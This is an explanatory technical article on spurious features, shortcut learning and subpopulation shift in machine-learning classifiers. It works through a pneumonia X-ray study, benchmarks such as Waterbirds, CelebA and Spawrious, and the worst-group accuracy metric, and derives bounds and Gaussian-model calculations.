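# Robustness to spurious correlations and subpopulation shift in learned representations

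## What spurious features and subpopulation shift are

In machine learning, a spurious feature is a property of the input that predicts the right answer in the training data but is irrelevant to the task, such as the background in a photo of a bird. A classifier, a program that assigns inputs to classes, can score very well by using such features as long as new data resemble the training data. Its accuracy drops when the mix of cases changes. Its accuracy on some kinds of case may have been low all along, even though its average accuracy was high. Researchers study the problem under several names, including shortcut learning, dataset bias and group robustness.

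### A pneumonia detector and its hospitals

In an example from radiology, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018). The pneumonia label appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans and 1.2% of the NIH scans. Most of the Mount Sinai scans were of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The software that extracted labels from the hospital's written reports also counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility.

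The hospital alone was therefore a strong predictor of pneumonia. Zech and colleagues scored a rule that ignored the image and ranked every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan, and it reached an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the probability that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance.) The trained network reached 0.931 on new scans from the same pool, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai scans alone and 0.733 on the NIH scans alone, so much of the pooled score must have come from telling the two hospitals apart. On scans from a third source, a patient network in Indiana, the trained network's AUC was 0.815. This is about the same as its AUC within a single hospital, but the figure is rough because the Indiana data had only 39 pneumonia cases.

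A second experiment isolates the cause better. The team drew cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, always with 5% pneumonia overall. Strengthening the link between hospital and disease raised the network's score on pooled test data from the two hospitals but lowered it in Indiana. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network scored 0.739 on the pooled data and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the pooled score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641.

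A separate network, trained only to identify which hospital a scan came from, was right on more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai scans. Heatmaps of its activity highlighted a metal token that technicians place on the patient, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. The pneumonia network may have used the token, or subtler traces of the scanner and the image processing. Later papers, for instance *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022), say that the pneumonia network relied on the token. The evidence for this is a little weaker than they suggest, because the heatmaps came from the network trained to identify hospitals.

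### Representation, last layer and ordinary training

A neural network classifier has two parts. All layers but the final one turn an input x into a list of numbers, φ(x), called the representation; each number is a feature. The last layer is linear. It multiplies every feature by a weight, adds up the results for each class, and so produces the class scores:

f(x) = W φ(x) + b

The network predicts the class with the highest score. In a pneumonia network, some features might respond to cloudy patches in the lungs and others to the token in the corner, and the weights in W determine how much each one counts. The network can fail because its representation lacks the feature the task needs, or because the last layer puts most of its weight on another feature even though the representation contains the right one. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that the second fault, which should be much easier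 to repair, is common.

Ordinary training sets all these weights by empirical risk minimisation (ERM): it looks for the network with the smallest average loss over the n training examples,

(1/n) · [ ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ) ]

where y is the correct label and the loss ℓ is a penalty for wrong or unsure predictions. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. Hospitals appear nowhere in this formula. A kind of case that makes up 1% of the training set has 1% of the weight in the average, and any feature that lowers the average is worth using. When the label goes together with some easily learned side property, ERM tends to produce a network that predicts from that property, as Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, explain in their survey of the field.

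### Attributes, groups and the two kinds of feature

An attribute is a property of an example other than its label, here the hospital. A group is all examples that share one label and one attribute value, which Ye and colleagues write as g = (y, a). Two labels and two hospitals make four groups, and the counts that Zech and colleagues give for the pooled scans are as follows.

| | Mount Sinai | NIH |
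|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 14,515 (9.4%) | 1,353 (0.9%) |
| No pneumonia | 27,881 (18.0%) | 110,767 (71.7%) |

Pneumonia patients at NIH are a minority group because they are rare in the training data and their hospital predicts the wrong label. A classifier that used only the hospital would miss every one of them, with little effect on its average accuracy.

A core feature is relevant to the task and has the same relation to the label in every group. Signs of infection in the lungs are a likely example. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task, and it may stop predicting the label elsewhere. It is often the way a representation encodes an attribute. The attribute is a property of the example, whether or not a network encodes it.

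In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other. Machine learning has mostly dropped this stricter meaning. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found that only 4% appealed to causation. Far more called a correlation spurious because it fails to carry over to new data (44%) or because it is irrelevant to the task (36%), and a single paper could do both. The causal test fits machine learning badly because a correlation can be stable and useful for prediction even when neither variable causes the other. In one of their examples, the tidal range and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so one could predict the tide fairly well from the brightness.

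A feature can also be irrelevant to the intended task and still predict the label on new data. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so drains show up in many X-rays with that label. Zech and colleagues warn that a network that detects drains could do well at many hospitals and still be of little use in an emergency department, where the patients who need a diagnosis have no drain yet. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on what the classifier is for. If the task were to name the landscape in a photograph, the bird would be the spurious feature. Bell and Wang attribute this to the intentions of developers and users. When two features predict the training labels equally well, it is impossible to tell from the labels alone which one is core. Someone has to add that information, for example through group labels (which record the group each example belongs to) or through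 an assumption about what sort of feature tends to be spurious.

### Subpopulation shift and domain shift

Groups make it possible to write down precisely what changes between training and use. Let P₁, …, Pₘ be the distributions of examples inside each of m groups. The training data are a mixture of them with proportions α, and the test data are a mixture of the same distributions with proportions β:

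P_train = α₁P₁ + α₂P₂ + … + αₘPₘ

P_test = β₁P₁ + β₂P₂ + … + βₘPₘ

Both sets of proportions are non-negative and add up to one. Subpopulation shift means that β differs from α while every Pᵢ stays the same. If a bad winter filled NIH with pneumonia patients, that group's share would rise, but X-rays from the group would look the same as before. This is an idealisation, because a new scanner at NIH would change the images within its groups, and the formula would no longer describe the shift.

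Under domain shift, the test data come from a source absent from training. Examples include the Indiana scans and the held-out hospital in Camelyon17, a benchmark of tissue slides for detecting tumours. A developer can prepare for subpopulation shift by measuring accuracy on each group in advance and calculating overall accuracy for any new mixture, but can't measure accuracy under domain shift until data from the new source arrive.

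Some cases fall between subpopulation shift and a shift to sources absent from training. In *WILDS*, a collection of benchmarks from real applications, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) mention a test source that was present in training but very rare. One of their datasets combines both shifts, because its test satellite images come from later years than the training images but from the same regions of the world.

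Papers use these terms differently. Koh and colleagues use "domain shift" as the umbrella term for both cases. Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), in *BREEDS*, use "subpopulation shift" for subpopulations absent from training, as when a classifier learns "dog" from poodles and terriers and then has to recognise Dalmatians. That is much closer to domain shift as defined above. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, apply the term to four basic types: a spurious correlation between attribute and label, a rare attribute value, a rare class, and an attribute value missing from training. Under their definition, subpopulation shift can hurt performance without any spurious correlation, simply because some class or attribute value had few training examples.

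### Average accuracy, worst-group accuracy and the worst mixture

Write aᵢ for a classifier's accuracy on group i. Its average accuracy on a test mixture is the weighted sum

A(β) = β₁a₁ + β₂a₂ + … + βₘaₘ

and its worst-group accuracy is the smallest of the aᵢ. Take two groups and suppose that classifier A gets 98% of the majority group right and 40% of the minority group. On a mixture of 95% majority and 5% minority its average is 0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × 40 = 95.1%. Reverse the mixture and the average becomes 0.05 × 98 + 0.95 × 40 = 42.9%. The classifier is the same, and so are the images inside each group. Now compare a classifier B with 92% and 88% (all of these figures are invented for the illustration).

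| Share of the majority group | Classifier A (98%, 40%) | Classifier B (92%, 88%) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95.1% | 91.8% |
| 50% | 69.0% | 90.0% |
| 5% | 42.9% | 88.2% |
| 0% | 40.0% | 88.0% |

A has the better average only when the majority group makes up more than about 89% of the data. Anyone comparing the two on a test set that resembled the training set would pick A.

The worst-group accuracy is the lowest average accuracy that any mixture of the groups can produce, and the bottom row of the table is one example. The average is a sum of the group accuracies aᵢ weighted by their proportions. Replacing every aᵢ with the minimum cannot increase the sum, and because the proportions add up to one, the result is exactly that minimum. A mixture that consists entirely of the worst group attains this bound. A developer who doesn't know the future mixture can therefore find the worst case over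 infinitely many test distributions by measuring accuracy on each of the m groups. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) states the same result for the loss, as a linear programme whose optimum lies at a corner of the set of mixtures.

Sagawa and colleagues trained a network with ERM on Waterbirds, a benchmark of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. The network's accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% on its worst group.

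Worst-group accuracy has two weaknesses. If the smallest group has 20 test examples, a single example can move the figure by five points. The guarantee also covers only mixtures of the groups that someone defined. Zech and colleagues discovered after the fact that Mount Sinai's data contained a further division. The inpatient wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell the two departments apart without error. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% in the inpatient wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. An evaluation with one group per hospital and label would have averaged over the two departments.

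### The idea of shortcut learning

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many separate failures of neural networks were instances of one phenomenon, and much of this vocabulary developed around their article. They defined a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fails on data from a different one. In their toy example, a small network learned to tell stars from moons. Every training star was at the top right or bottom left of the image and every moon at the top left or bottom right, and the network learned the positions. When the shapes moved, its accuracy fell to chance. Shape, position and the number of white pixels all distinguished stars from moons in the training images, so no test on similar images could have shown which rule the network had learned.

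The article drew on older observations, some of them about animals. Rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by colour had smelled the paint. In computer vision, *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) had shown that systems that recognised cows on alpine pastures missed or misclassified them on a beach. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* soon reported the same pattern in medicine, where networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

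Newer and larger medical models still show signs of relying on spurious features. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add a single disease to normal chest X-rays, then tested four existing models on the edited images. Two were foundation models (large models trained for general use). In all four, adding one disease also shifted the predictions for other diseases. Some of that shift was probably correct, because the generator often added an enlarged heart without being told to.

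Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, studied chest drains as a possible shortcut in MedCLIP, a model trained on both X-rays and medical text. Classifiers trained on its frozen representation detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.840 in patients with drains and 0.812 in patients without. An older network they cite scored 0.940 and 0.770. The smaller gap is encouraging, but the drain labels were unreliable. Of five images the team inspected by eye, three had a drain that the labels missed.

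## Waterbirds and other benchmarks with labelled groups

To measure worst-group accuracy, researchers need test data in which every example has a known label and a known attribute. Several public datasets supply both. Papers on spurious features mostly report results on the same few, and Waterbirds is one of the most used.

### The construction of Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds from two photo collections. The birds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species and a pixel-level outline of each bird. The backgrounds come from Places, a collection of scene photographs. The team cut out each bird along its outline and pasted it onto a water background (ocean or natural lake) or a land background (bamboo forest or broadleaf forest). Seabirds such as albatrosses, gulls and puffins count as waterbirds, as do waterfowl such as mallards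 and grebes. All other species count as landbirds.

In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. In the validation and test sets, half the birds of each kind are on each background. Researchers use the validation set to choose a method's settings. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026), a paper on generating extra training images, gives the counts.

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
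|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| Total | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |

The two small training counts are easy to swap, but the 95% rule distinguishes them, since 184 is 5% of the 3,682 landbirds and 56 is 5% of the 1,113 waterbirds. Adding up the test counts also reveals a misprint in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025), which gives 2,225 for each landbird group. The test total would then be 5,734.

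Waterbirds fits the formula for subpopulation shift unusually well. Because the team chose the backgrounds, a waterbird on land is the same kind of image in training and testing, and only the proportions of the groups change. In the table's order, the groups make up 73.0%, 3.8%, 1.2% and 22.0% of the training set and 38.9%, 38.9%, 11.1% and 11.1% of the test set.

Now take a classifier that reads only the background, answering "waterbird" for water and "landbird" for land. It gets all landbirds on land and all waterbirds on water right, and everything else wrong:

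- training accuracy: (3,498 + 1,057) / 4,795 = 95.0%
- test accuracy: (2,255 + 642) / 5,794 = 50.0%
- worst-group accuracy: 0%

Classifying every bird as a landbird would give higher accuracy on the test set, 77.8%, but again 0% in the worst group. The ERM network of Sagawa and colleagues reached 60.0% in its worst group, so it must have used the bird itself to some extent.

### How papers average accuracy over the groups

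The "average accuracy" in papers on Waterbirds is usually not the share of test images that the classifier gets right. Sagawa and colleagues measure the accuracy in each test group and then weight the groups by their proportions in training:

average = (3,498·a₁ + 184·a₂ + 56·a₃ + 1,057·a₄) / 4,795

where a₁ to a₄ are the test accuracies in the order of the table. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, define average accuracy in the same way. The aim is to estimate how the classifier would do on new data that resemble the training data, which the evenly divided test set does not.

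By this convention, the background-only classifier has an average test accuracy of 95.0%, even though it gets half of the test images wrong. Waterbirds on land have a weight of only 1.2%, so an error rate of 40% in that group lowers the average by less than half a percentage point. Averages from two papers are comparable only if both weight the groups the same way. The choice matters less on CelebA, because its test set has roughly the same group proportions as its training set.

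### A validation set unlike the training set

Developers normally set aside part of the training data for validation, so rare groups are just as rare in the validation set. The Waterbirds validation set, however, is a quarter the size of the training set but contains more than twice as many waterbirds on land, 133 in total. With the training proportions, it would contain about 14, and a single image would change the accuracy in that group by about seven points.

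Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds on purpose, to compare methods under stable settings. They warned that tuning for worst-group accuracy would probably be harder and noisier with a skewed validation set. Results on Waterbirds therefore somewhat overstate the performance of methods that use the validation set, especially those that also train on it. Hill and colleagues avoid this by taking their held-out data for Waterbirds from the training set.

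### Wrong labels in Waterbirds

Some landbirds in Waterbirds are mislabelled as waterbirds. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, traces the error to a text search for "tern", a kind of seabird, which also matched "Western" in the names of the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood-Pewee. A table of species in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) also lists the Eastern Towhee, a bird of woods and thickets, under "water", probably for the same reason.

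The counts are consistent with three species being wrongly labelled as waterbirds. The split table lists 2,663 waterbirds in total, or 22.6% of all the photographs. CUB has about 59 photographs per species, so relabelling three species as landbirds lowers the share to 21.1%, the figure Alavi gives for correct labels.

The roughly 177 wrong labels are a small share of the dataset, but they make up 6.6% of the waterbirds, which include the smallest group. A classifier that correctly calls a meadowlark in a forest a landbird is marked wrong, which lowers its accuracy on that group. If it classified every bird correctly, including the three mislabelled species, its measured accuracy on waterbirds would be only about 93%. Luo and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% for one established method, so small differences near that level may have little to do with backgrounds. A network can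 still score above 93% by learning the wrong labels, because the same species are mislabelled in the training data.

About 4% of CUB's own species labels are wrong, according to *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020). Most of these errors probably do no harm in Waterbirds, since a gull mislabelled as another kind of gull is still labelled a waterbird. Hill and colleagues mention the wrong Waterbirds labels, citing *MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022), but keep them, as is standard. Correcting them would make new results harder to compare with old ones.

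### CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments

CelebA is a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces. The label is hair colour (blond or not) and the attribute is gender. The training set has 71,629 non-blond women, 66,874 non-blond men, 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men.

The test set contains only 180 blond men. At 88% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.88 × 0.12 / 180), or about 2.4 points, so a 95% confidence interval extends nearly five points each way. Luo and colleagues list two well-known methods at 88.3% and 88.9% on the worst group, a difference of about one photograph. The error margins in papers usually measure variation between training runs and leave out the uncertainty from testing every run on the same 180 men. Comparing two methods on the same images can be more precise if the methods tend to fail on the same men, but it requires their individual predictions.

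In MultiNLI, the classifier has to decide whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. Crowdworkers wrote many of the contradictions with a negation, so the attribute is whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". In the training set, 7% of pairs have such a word, and 76% of those are contradictions. The smallest group, entailment with a negation, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs.

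The labels of the official MultiNLI test set are hidden behind an online leaderboard, so the set cannot be used to measure accuracy by group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore pooled and shuffled the public data and split them again, with 50% for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing. The larger test set has 886 examples in its smallest group. Models that use this split are trained on far less of MultiNLI than the usual 90%, so their average accuracies are not comparable with leaderboard scores.

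CivilComments consists of online comments labelled "toxic" or "not toxic". The attribute is whether a comment mentions a demographic identity, such as a race, gender or religion. Hill and colleagues point out that two versions are in use. One merges all identities into a single attribute and so has four groups. The smallest group, toxic comments that mention no identity, has 12,731 training examples. The other version keeps the identities separate. Yang and colleagues use eight identities, and their smallest group has 1,003 examples. Worst-group accuracies cannot be compared between the two versions.

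The background-only calculation can be repeated for each benchmark with the best possible rule that uses only the attribute. The table compares this rule's training accuracy with that of always guessing the largest class. Both columns are calculated from the group counts in Hill and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Smallest training group | Same group in test set | Always the largest class | Best rule from the attribute alone |
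|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 (1.2%) | 642 | 76.8% | 95.0% |
| CelebA | 1,387 (0.9%) | 180 | 85.1% | 85.1% |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 (0.7%) | 886 | 33.4% | 38.1% |
| CivilComments (merged) | 12,731 (4.7%) | 6,455 | 88.7% | 88.7% |

Waterbirds is exceptional in that knowing the background alone makes a guess at the label more accurate. On CelebA, knowing only the gender doesn't, because most of the women aren't blond either. Gender is useful only in combination with the hair. In the training set, the odds of being blond are about 15 times as high for a woman as for a man, so an optimal classifier for these data would need correspondingly stronger evidence from the hair before calling a man blond. It would miss blond men in poor light whom it would have recognised as blond if they had been women.

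The benchmarks therefore differ in what makes their worst group hard. Yang and colleagues classify Waterbirds and CelebA as cases of spurious correlation that also have a rare class. They classify MultiNLI as having a rare attribute value, and CivilComments as having both a rare attribute value and a rare class. A method that improves the worst group on CivilComments may simply be better at detecting toxic comments.

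### Two datasets called MetaShift

MetaShift is a large collection of photographs sorted by context, from which researchers have built benchmarks for classifying cats and dogs. Yang and colleagues use a version with 2,276 training, 349 validation and 874 test images. Even the smallest of its four groups makes up 8.6% of the training set.

Luo and colleagues use another version, with 1,024 training, 81 validation and 460 test images. Its training cats are on sofas and beds, and its training dogs are with benches and bikes. All the validation and test images show cats and dogs on shelves, a background that never occurs in training. The "worst group" is whichever animal the classifier recognises less well on shelves. This is closer to domain shift than to a change in proportions, and no reweighting of the training groups could produce the test distribution. Papers call both versions MetaShift,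 so readers have to check the image counts to tell which one a result refers to.

### More groups and several spurious features

Waterbirds and CelebA each have two classes and one spurious feature, and by 2023 several teams thought they were too easy. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Spawrious* that an existing method already reached 90.5% worst-group accuracy. The newer benchmarks have more classes, groups or spurious features.

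UrbanCars has two spurious features, the background and an object next to the car. The label is the type of car, urban or country. The background and the object, for instance a stop sign or a cow, are also each urban or country, which makes eight groups. In training, the background and the object each match the class 95% of the time, and *Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes the object's agreement as independent. *ExMap* (2024) has 4,000 training images per class. With independent agreement, both features match in about 3,610 of these, only the object matches in 190, only the background matches in 190, and neither matches in 10. The test set has 1,000 images, an average of 125 per group.

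Two cues make it possible to see whether a remedy for one increases the damage from the other. Researchers call this the Whac-a-Mole effect. Alavi explains it with a linear model in which each feature adds to the evidence for the right class or subtracts from it. The size of its contribution is the logarithm of the odds that it agrees with the label, and for a cue that agrees 95% of the time this is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. Suppose that the car itself contributes 2.0 (an invented value). For an image with the wrong background and the right object, the total is

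2.0 − 2.94 + 2.94 = 2.0

which is positive, so the classifier is right. Now suppose that a remedy makes it ignore the object. The total becomes

2.0 − 2.94 = −0.94

and the classifier is wrong. The object had been cancelling out the misleading background. Images with both cues wrong go from −3.88 to −0.94, so they come closer to a correct answer without reaching it. Worst-group accuracy does not change in this example, but one group has gone from right to wrong. In Alavi's model, removing a spurious feature never lowers worst-group accuracy, though it can lower the accuracy of other groups. For this reason, papers on UrbanCars also report the loss of accuracy for each cue separately.

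Joshi and colleagues introduced two datasets with four classes each as part of their SpuCo project. SpuCoAnimals contains ImageNet photographs of landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs. Landbirds tend to appear on land, waterbirds on water, small dogs indoors and big dogs outdoors. Each class has 10,500 training images, with 20 in the majority group for every one in the minority group. Many networks are pretrained on ImageNet, possibly on some of these same photographs, so the team used a network trained on other data.

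In SpuCoSun, the background is the core feature and the object is spurious. The classifier predicts the type of place (recreational, residential, cultural or infrastructure), and an image generator has added one of four kinds of object (sports equipment, fruit and vegetables, baked goods or containers), which makes 16 groups. Each class has one usual kind of object, which appears in 98.5% of its training images, and each of the other three kinds appears in 0.5%. The paper gives 28,092 training images once as the total and once as the number per class. A minority group therefore has about 35 images if 28,092 is the total, or about 140 if it is the number per class.

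SpuCoSun also varies how quickly a network can learn the spurious feature. The sports equipment is always a golf ball in the fast version, but may be a basketball, a golf ball or a tennis ball in the slow version. ERM's worst-group accuracy was 21.9% on the fast version and 29.3% on the slow one, while its average accuracy was about 96%. The slow version is useful for testing methods that look for minority examples among a network's early mistakes, because the network's early predictions on it depend less exclusively on the spurious feature.

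Joshi and colleagues found that the gap between average and worst-group accuracy, averaged over the eight remedies and ERM, grew with the number of groups. It was at most 5 points with four groups, nearly 10 with eight and 18 with sixteen. The datasets differ in many other ways, and they say a controlled comparison is impossible. Part of the increase is also statistical, because the lowest of sixteen noisy measurements tends to be lower than the lowest of four.

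Spawrious consists entirely of generated images. Lynch and colleagues generated 152,064 pictures of four dog breeds in six settings, and discarded those for which a captioning program did not mention key words such as "dog". In the one-to-one version, each breed has its own usual background in training. Bulldogs, for example, are in the desert in 97% of their images in one part of the training data and 87% in another, and on a beach in the rest. The difference between the two parts suggests that the background is unreliable. In the test set, every breed appears on a background that it never had in training. At two of the three difficulty levels, that background is always another breed's usual training background, so a classifier that relied on these associations would get every test image wrong.

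The many-to-many version links pairs of breeds with pairs of backgrounds. In training, bulldogs and dachshunds appear on dirt and in the jungle, while labradors and corgis appear in snow and on beaches. The test set swaps the two pairs of backgrounds. The background in a training image narrows the choice to two breeds but doesn't distinguish between them, so the classifier also has to learn something about the dogs.

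Each version comes in easy, medium and hard forms. Lynch and colleagues ranked these by ERM's accuracy and offer no theory of why some combinations are harder. With a small network, ERM's test accuracy ranged from 72.5% on the easy many-to-many form to 47.0% on the hard one. Random guessing would give 25%. None of the methods they tried in 2023 got above 70% on the hardest form, even with a larger network. The test combinations of breed and background do not appear in training, although every breed does, and so does every background except the snow in the medium one-to-one form. Good accuracy in every training group therefore does not guarantee good accuracy on the Spawrious test set, although it would on a new mixture of the same groups.

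## Why predictions from core features hold up across subpopulations

A classifier that is equally accurate in every group keeps the same average accuracy when the mix of groups changes. Classifiers that use only core features come close to equal accuracy across groups, because within a class those features should have the same distribution whatever the value of the attribute. The premises of this argument are harder to defend than its logic.

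### From conditional independence to stable accuracy

Let z be the features that the classifier uses, and suppose that z is independent of the attribute a given the label y:

P(z | y, a) = P(z | y)

On Waterbirds, this means that waterbirds on land have the same distribution of features as waterbirds on water. Background features don't meet this condition, but features of the bird alone do, provided that backgrounds were chosen independently of the individual bird within each class.

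1. The prediction depends only on z, so it is also independent of the attribute given the label.
2. Among examples with label y, the classifier is therefore right equally often for every attribute value. Call this accuracy r(y).
3. The average accuracy on any mixture of the groups is the sum of P(y) · r(y) over the classes.

The proportions of the attribute values do not appear in this sum, so moving waterbirds from water to land leaves the average accuracy unchanged. Making waterbirds rarer can change it, if the classifier recognises them better or worse than landbirds. All groups in a class have the same accuracy, so the worst-group accuracy equals the accuracy on the worst class.

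Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, prove the same result for demographic attributes, where the resulting property is known in fairness research as separation, or equalised odds. They also trained models on data in which two groups had the same proportion of positive cases, then tested them on data in which the proportions increasingly differed. For models trained to satisfy the condition approximately, the gap in error rates between groups stayed small, at 0.05 before the shift and 0.03 after.

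Requiring the features to be independent of the attribute overall, P(z | a) = P(z), would be a mistake on Waterbirds, because a perfect classifier would violate this requirement. In the training set, 85.2% of the images with a water background show a waterbird, compared with 1.6% of those with a land background. A classifier whose predictions were independent of the background would predict "waterbird" equally often on both. By a bound that Parikh and colleagues cite, its error rates on the two backgrounds would add up to at least 83.6 percentage points, the difference between the two waterbird percentages.

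Independence given the label does not make features useful unless they also predict the label. For example, a rule that calls every bird a landbird satisfies the independence condition but misclassifies every waterbird.

Whether core features satisfy the condition depends partly on whether the label causes the features or the reverse. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) study predictors whose output would stay the same if an example's attribute had been different. They prove that when the label causes the features, as a bird's species determines its plumage, the output of such a predictor is independent of the attribute given the label. When the features cause the label, the output may instead be independent of the attribute overall. This can happen when a model uses a product review's text to predict how many readers will vote it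 helpful, and the type of product influences both the review's tone and the votes.

MultiNLI belongs to the first case, because crowdworkers wrote sentences to fit an assigned label. Veitch and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss for outputs that differed between sentences with and without a negation. The penalty improved worst-group accuracy considerably when applied within each label, but did not improve on ordinary training when applied to the whole dataset.

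*Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction* (2022) shows that, conversely, when the label causes the features, the best predictor among those whose risk is unaffected by such shifts satisfies the condition. However, *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) shows that a predictor can satisfy the condition and still change its output when the attribute of a single example changes. The argument about group accuracies still holds, because it requires only the independence.

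### A bound on the change in risk

Real classifiers satisfy the condition only roughly, so it helps to know how much a given violation can cost. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, give a bound. Let Rᵢ be the risk in group i, meaning the expected loss, and let α and β again be the group proportions in training and testing. Then

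|R_test − R_train| ≤ d(α, β) · (R_max − R_min)

where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest group risks and

d(α, β) = ½ · (|β₁ − α₁| + |β₂ − α₂| + … + |βₘ − αₘ|)

is the total variation distance between the two mixes. It equals the share of the data that has to move from one group to another to turn the first mix into the second. In the worst case, all of that share leaves the group with the lowest risk and enters the group with the highest.

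If the loss is 1 for each error and 0 for each correct answer, the risk is the error rate, so the bound applies to accuracy. In the earlier example, reversing the 95:5 mix is a distance of 0.9. The bound is therefore 0.9 × 58 = 52.2 points for classifier A (98% and 40%) and 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 points for classifier B (92% and 88%). Both figures equal the actual fall in average accuracy, because the bound always holds with equality when there are two groups.

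With more groups, the direction of the shift matters too. The distance between the training and test mixes of Waterbirds is 0.45. The rule that reads only the background has a gap of 100 points between groups, and its accuracy falls by the full 45 points. The rule that always answers "landbird" also has a gap of 100 points, but its accuracy rises by one point, because the proportion of landbirds hardly differs between the two sets. For any classifier that satisfies the independence condition, one can apply the bound to the two classes instead of the four groups. The distance is then only 0.0105, so accuracy can differ by at most about one point between the training and test mixes.

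The bound treats the classifier as fixed. Kim and colleagues also consider training a classifier to minimise average risk on an increasingly skewed mix of groups. They take two groups with balanced labels. In one, a binary spurious feature always equals the label, and in the other it is always the opposite. As the first group's share rises, the second group's risk minus the first's never decreases. In a simulation with TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data, the majority groups made up 90% of the training data. Accuracy was about 66% averaged over the groups, but about 31% in the worst group.

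### The price in a Gaussian model

Ignoring a spurious feature usually costs some accuracy on data that resemble the training set. A small model from Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, makes the cost easy to calculate. Let the label y and the attribute a each be +1 or −1, with both labels equally common. The core feature is normally distributed with mean y and variance 1, and the spurious feature with mean a and variance 1. Given y and a, the two are independent. A linear rule gives them weights w_c and w_s and predicts the sign of the weighted sum. With Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, its accuracy is

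Φ((w_c + w_s) / √(w_c² + w_s²)) where attribute and label agree

Φ((w_c − w_s) / √(w_c² + w_s²)) where they conflict

A classifier that uses only the core feature (w_s = 0) has an accuracy of Φ(1) = 84.1% in every group. Adding the core and spurious features with equal weight raises accuracy to Φ(√2) = 92.1% in groups where they agree, but lowers it to 50% in groups where they conflict, because their means cancel.

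| Share of examples where attribute and label agree | Core feature alone | Sum of both features |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.1% | 92.1% |
| 95% | 84.1% | 90.0% |
| 81% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 50% | 84.1% | 71.1% |
| 5% | 84.1% | 52.1% |

At 95% agreement, the figure for Waterbirds, using only the core feature instead of the plain sum of both features lowers average accuracy by 5.9 points but raises accuracy by 34.1 points in the groups where the features conflict. The two rules have equal average accuracy at about 81% agreement. The plain sum is close to the best linear rule for 95% agreement, which gives the spurious feature about three quarters of the core feature's weight. That rule's accuracy is 90.2% on average and 57.7% in the conflicting groups.

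Garg and colleagues prove that the linear rule with the best worst-group accuracy gives the spurious feature zero weight, because any other weight lowers accuracy on one of the two groups below Φ(1). They compare this rule with two specialist classifiers, one for examples where the attribute and label agree and one for the rest, each of which would reach 92.1% accuracy here. Their method trains separate parts of a network for easy and hard examples, and they argue that this removes the gap between the single rule and the specialists.

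In the Gaussian model, no rule can average more than 84.1% accuracy when the attribute and label agree half the time, because the spurious feature then carries no information about the label. Worst-group accuracy can't exceed the average, so the method can't raise it above 84.1% either. Choosing the right specialist would require knowing whether the attribute agrees with the label, which amounts to knowing the label. The method may still help on photographs, where a network can learn better features.

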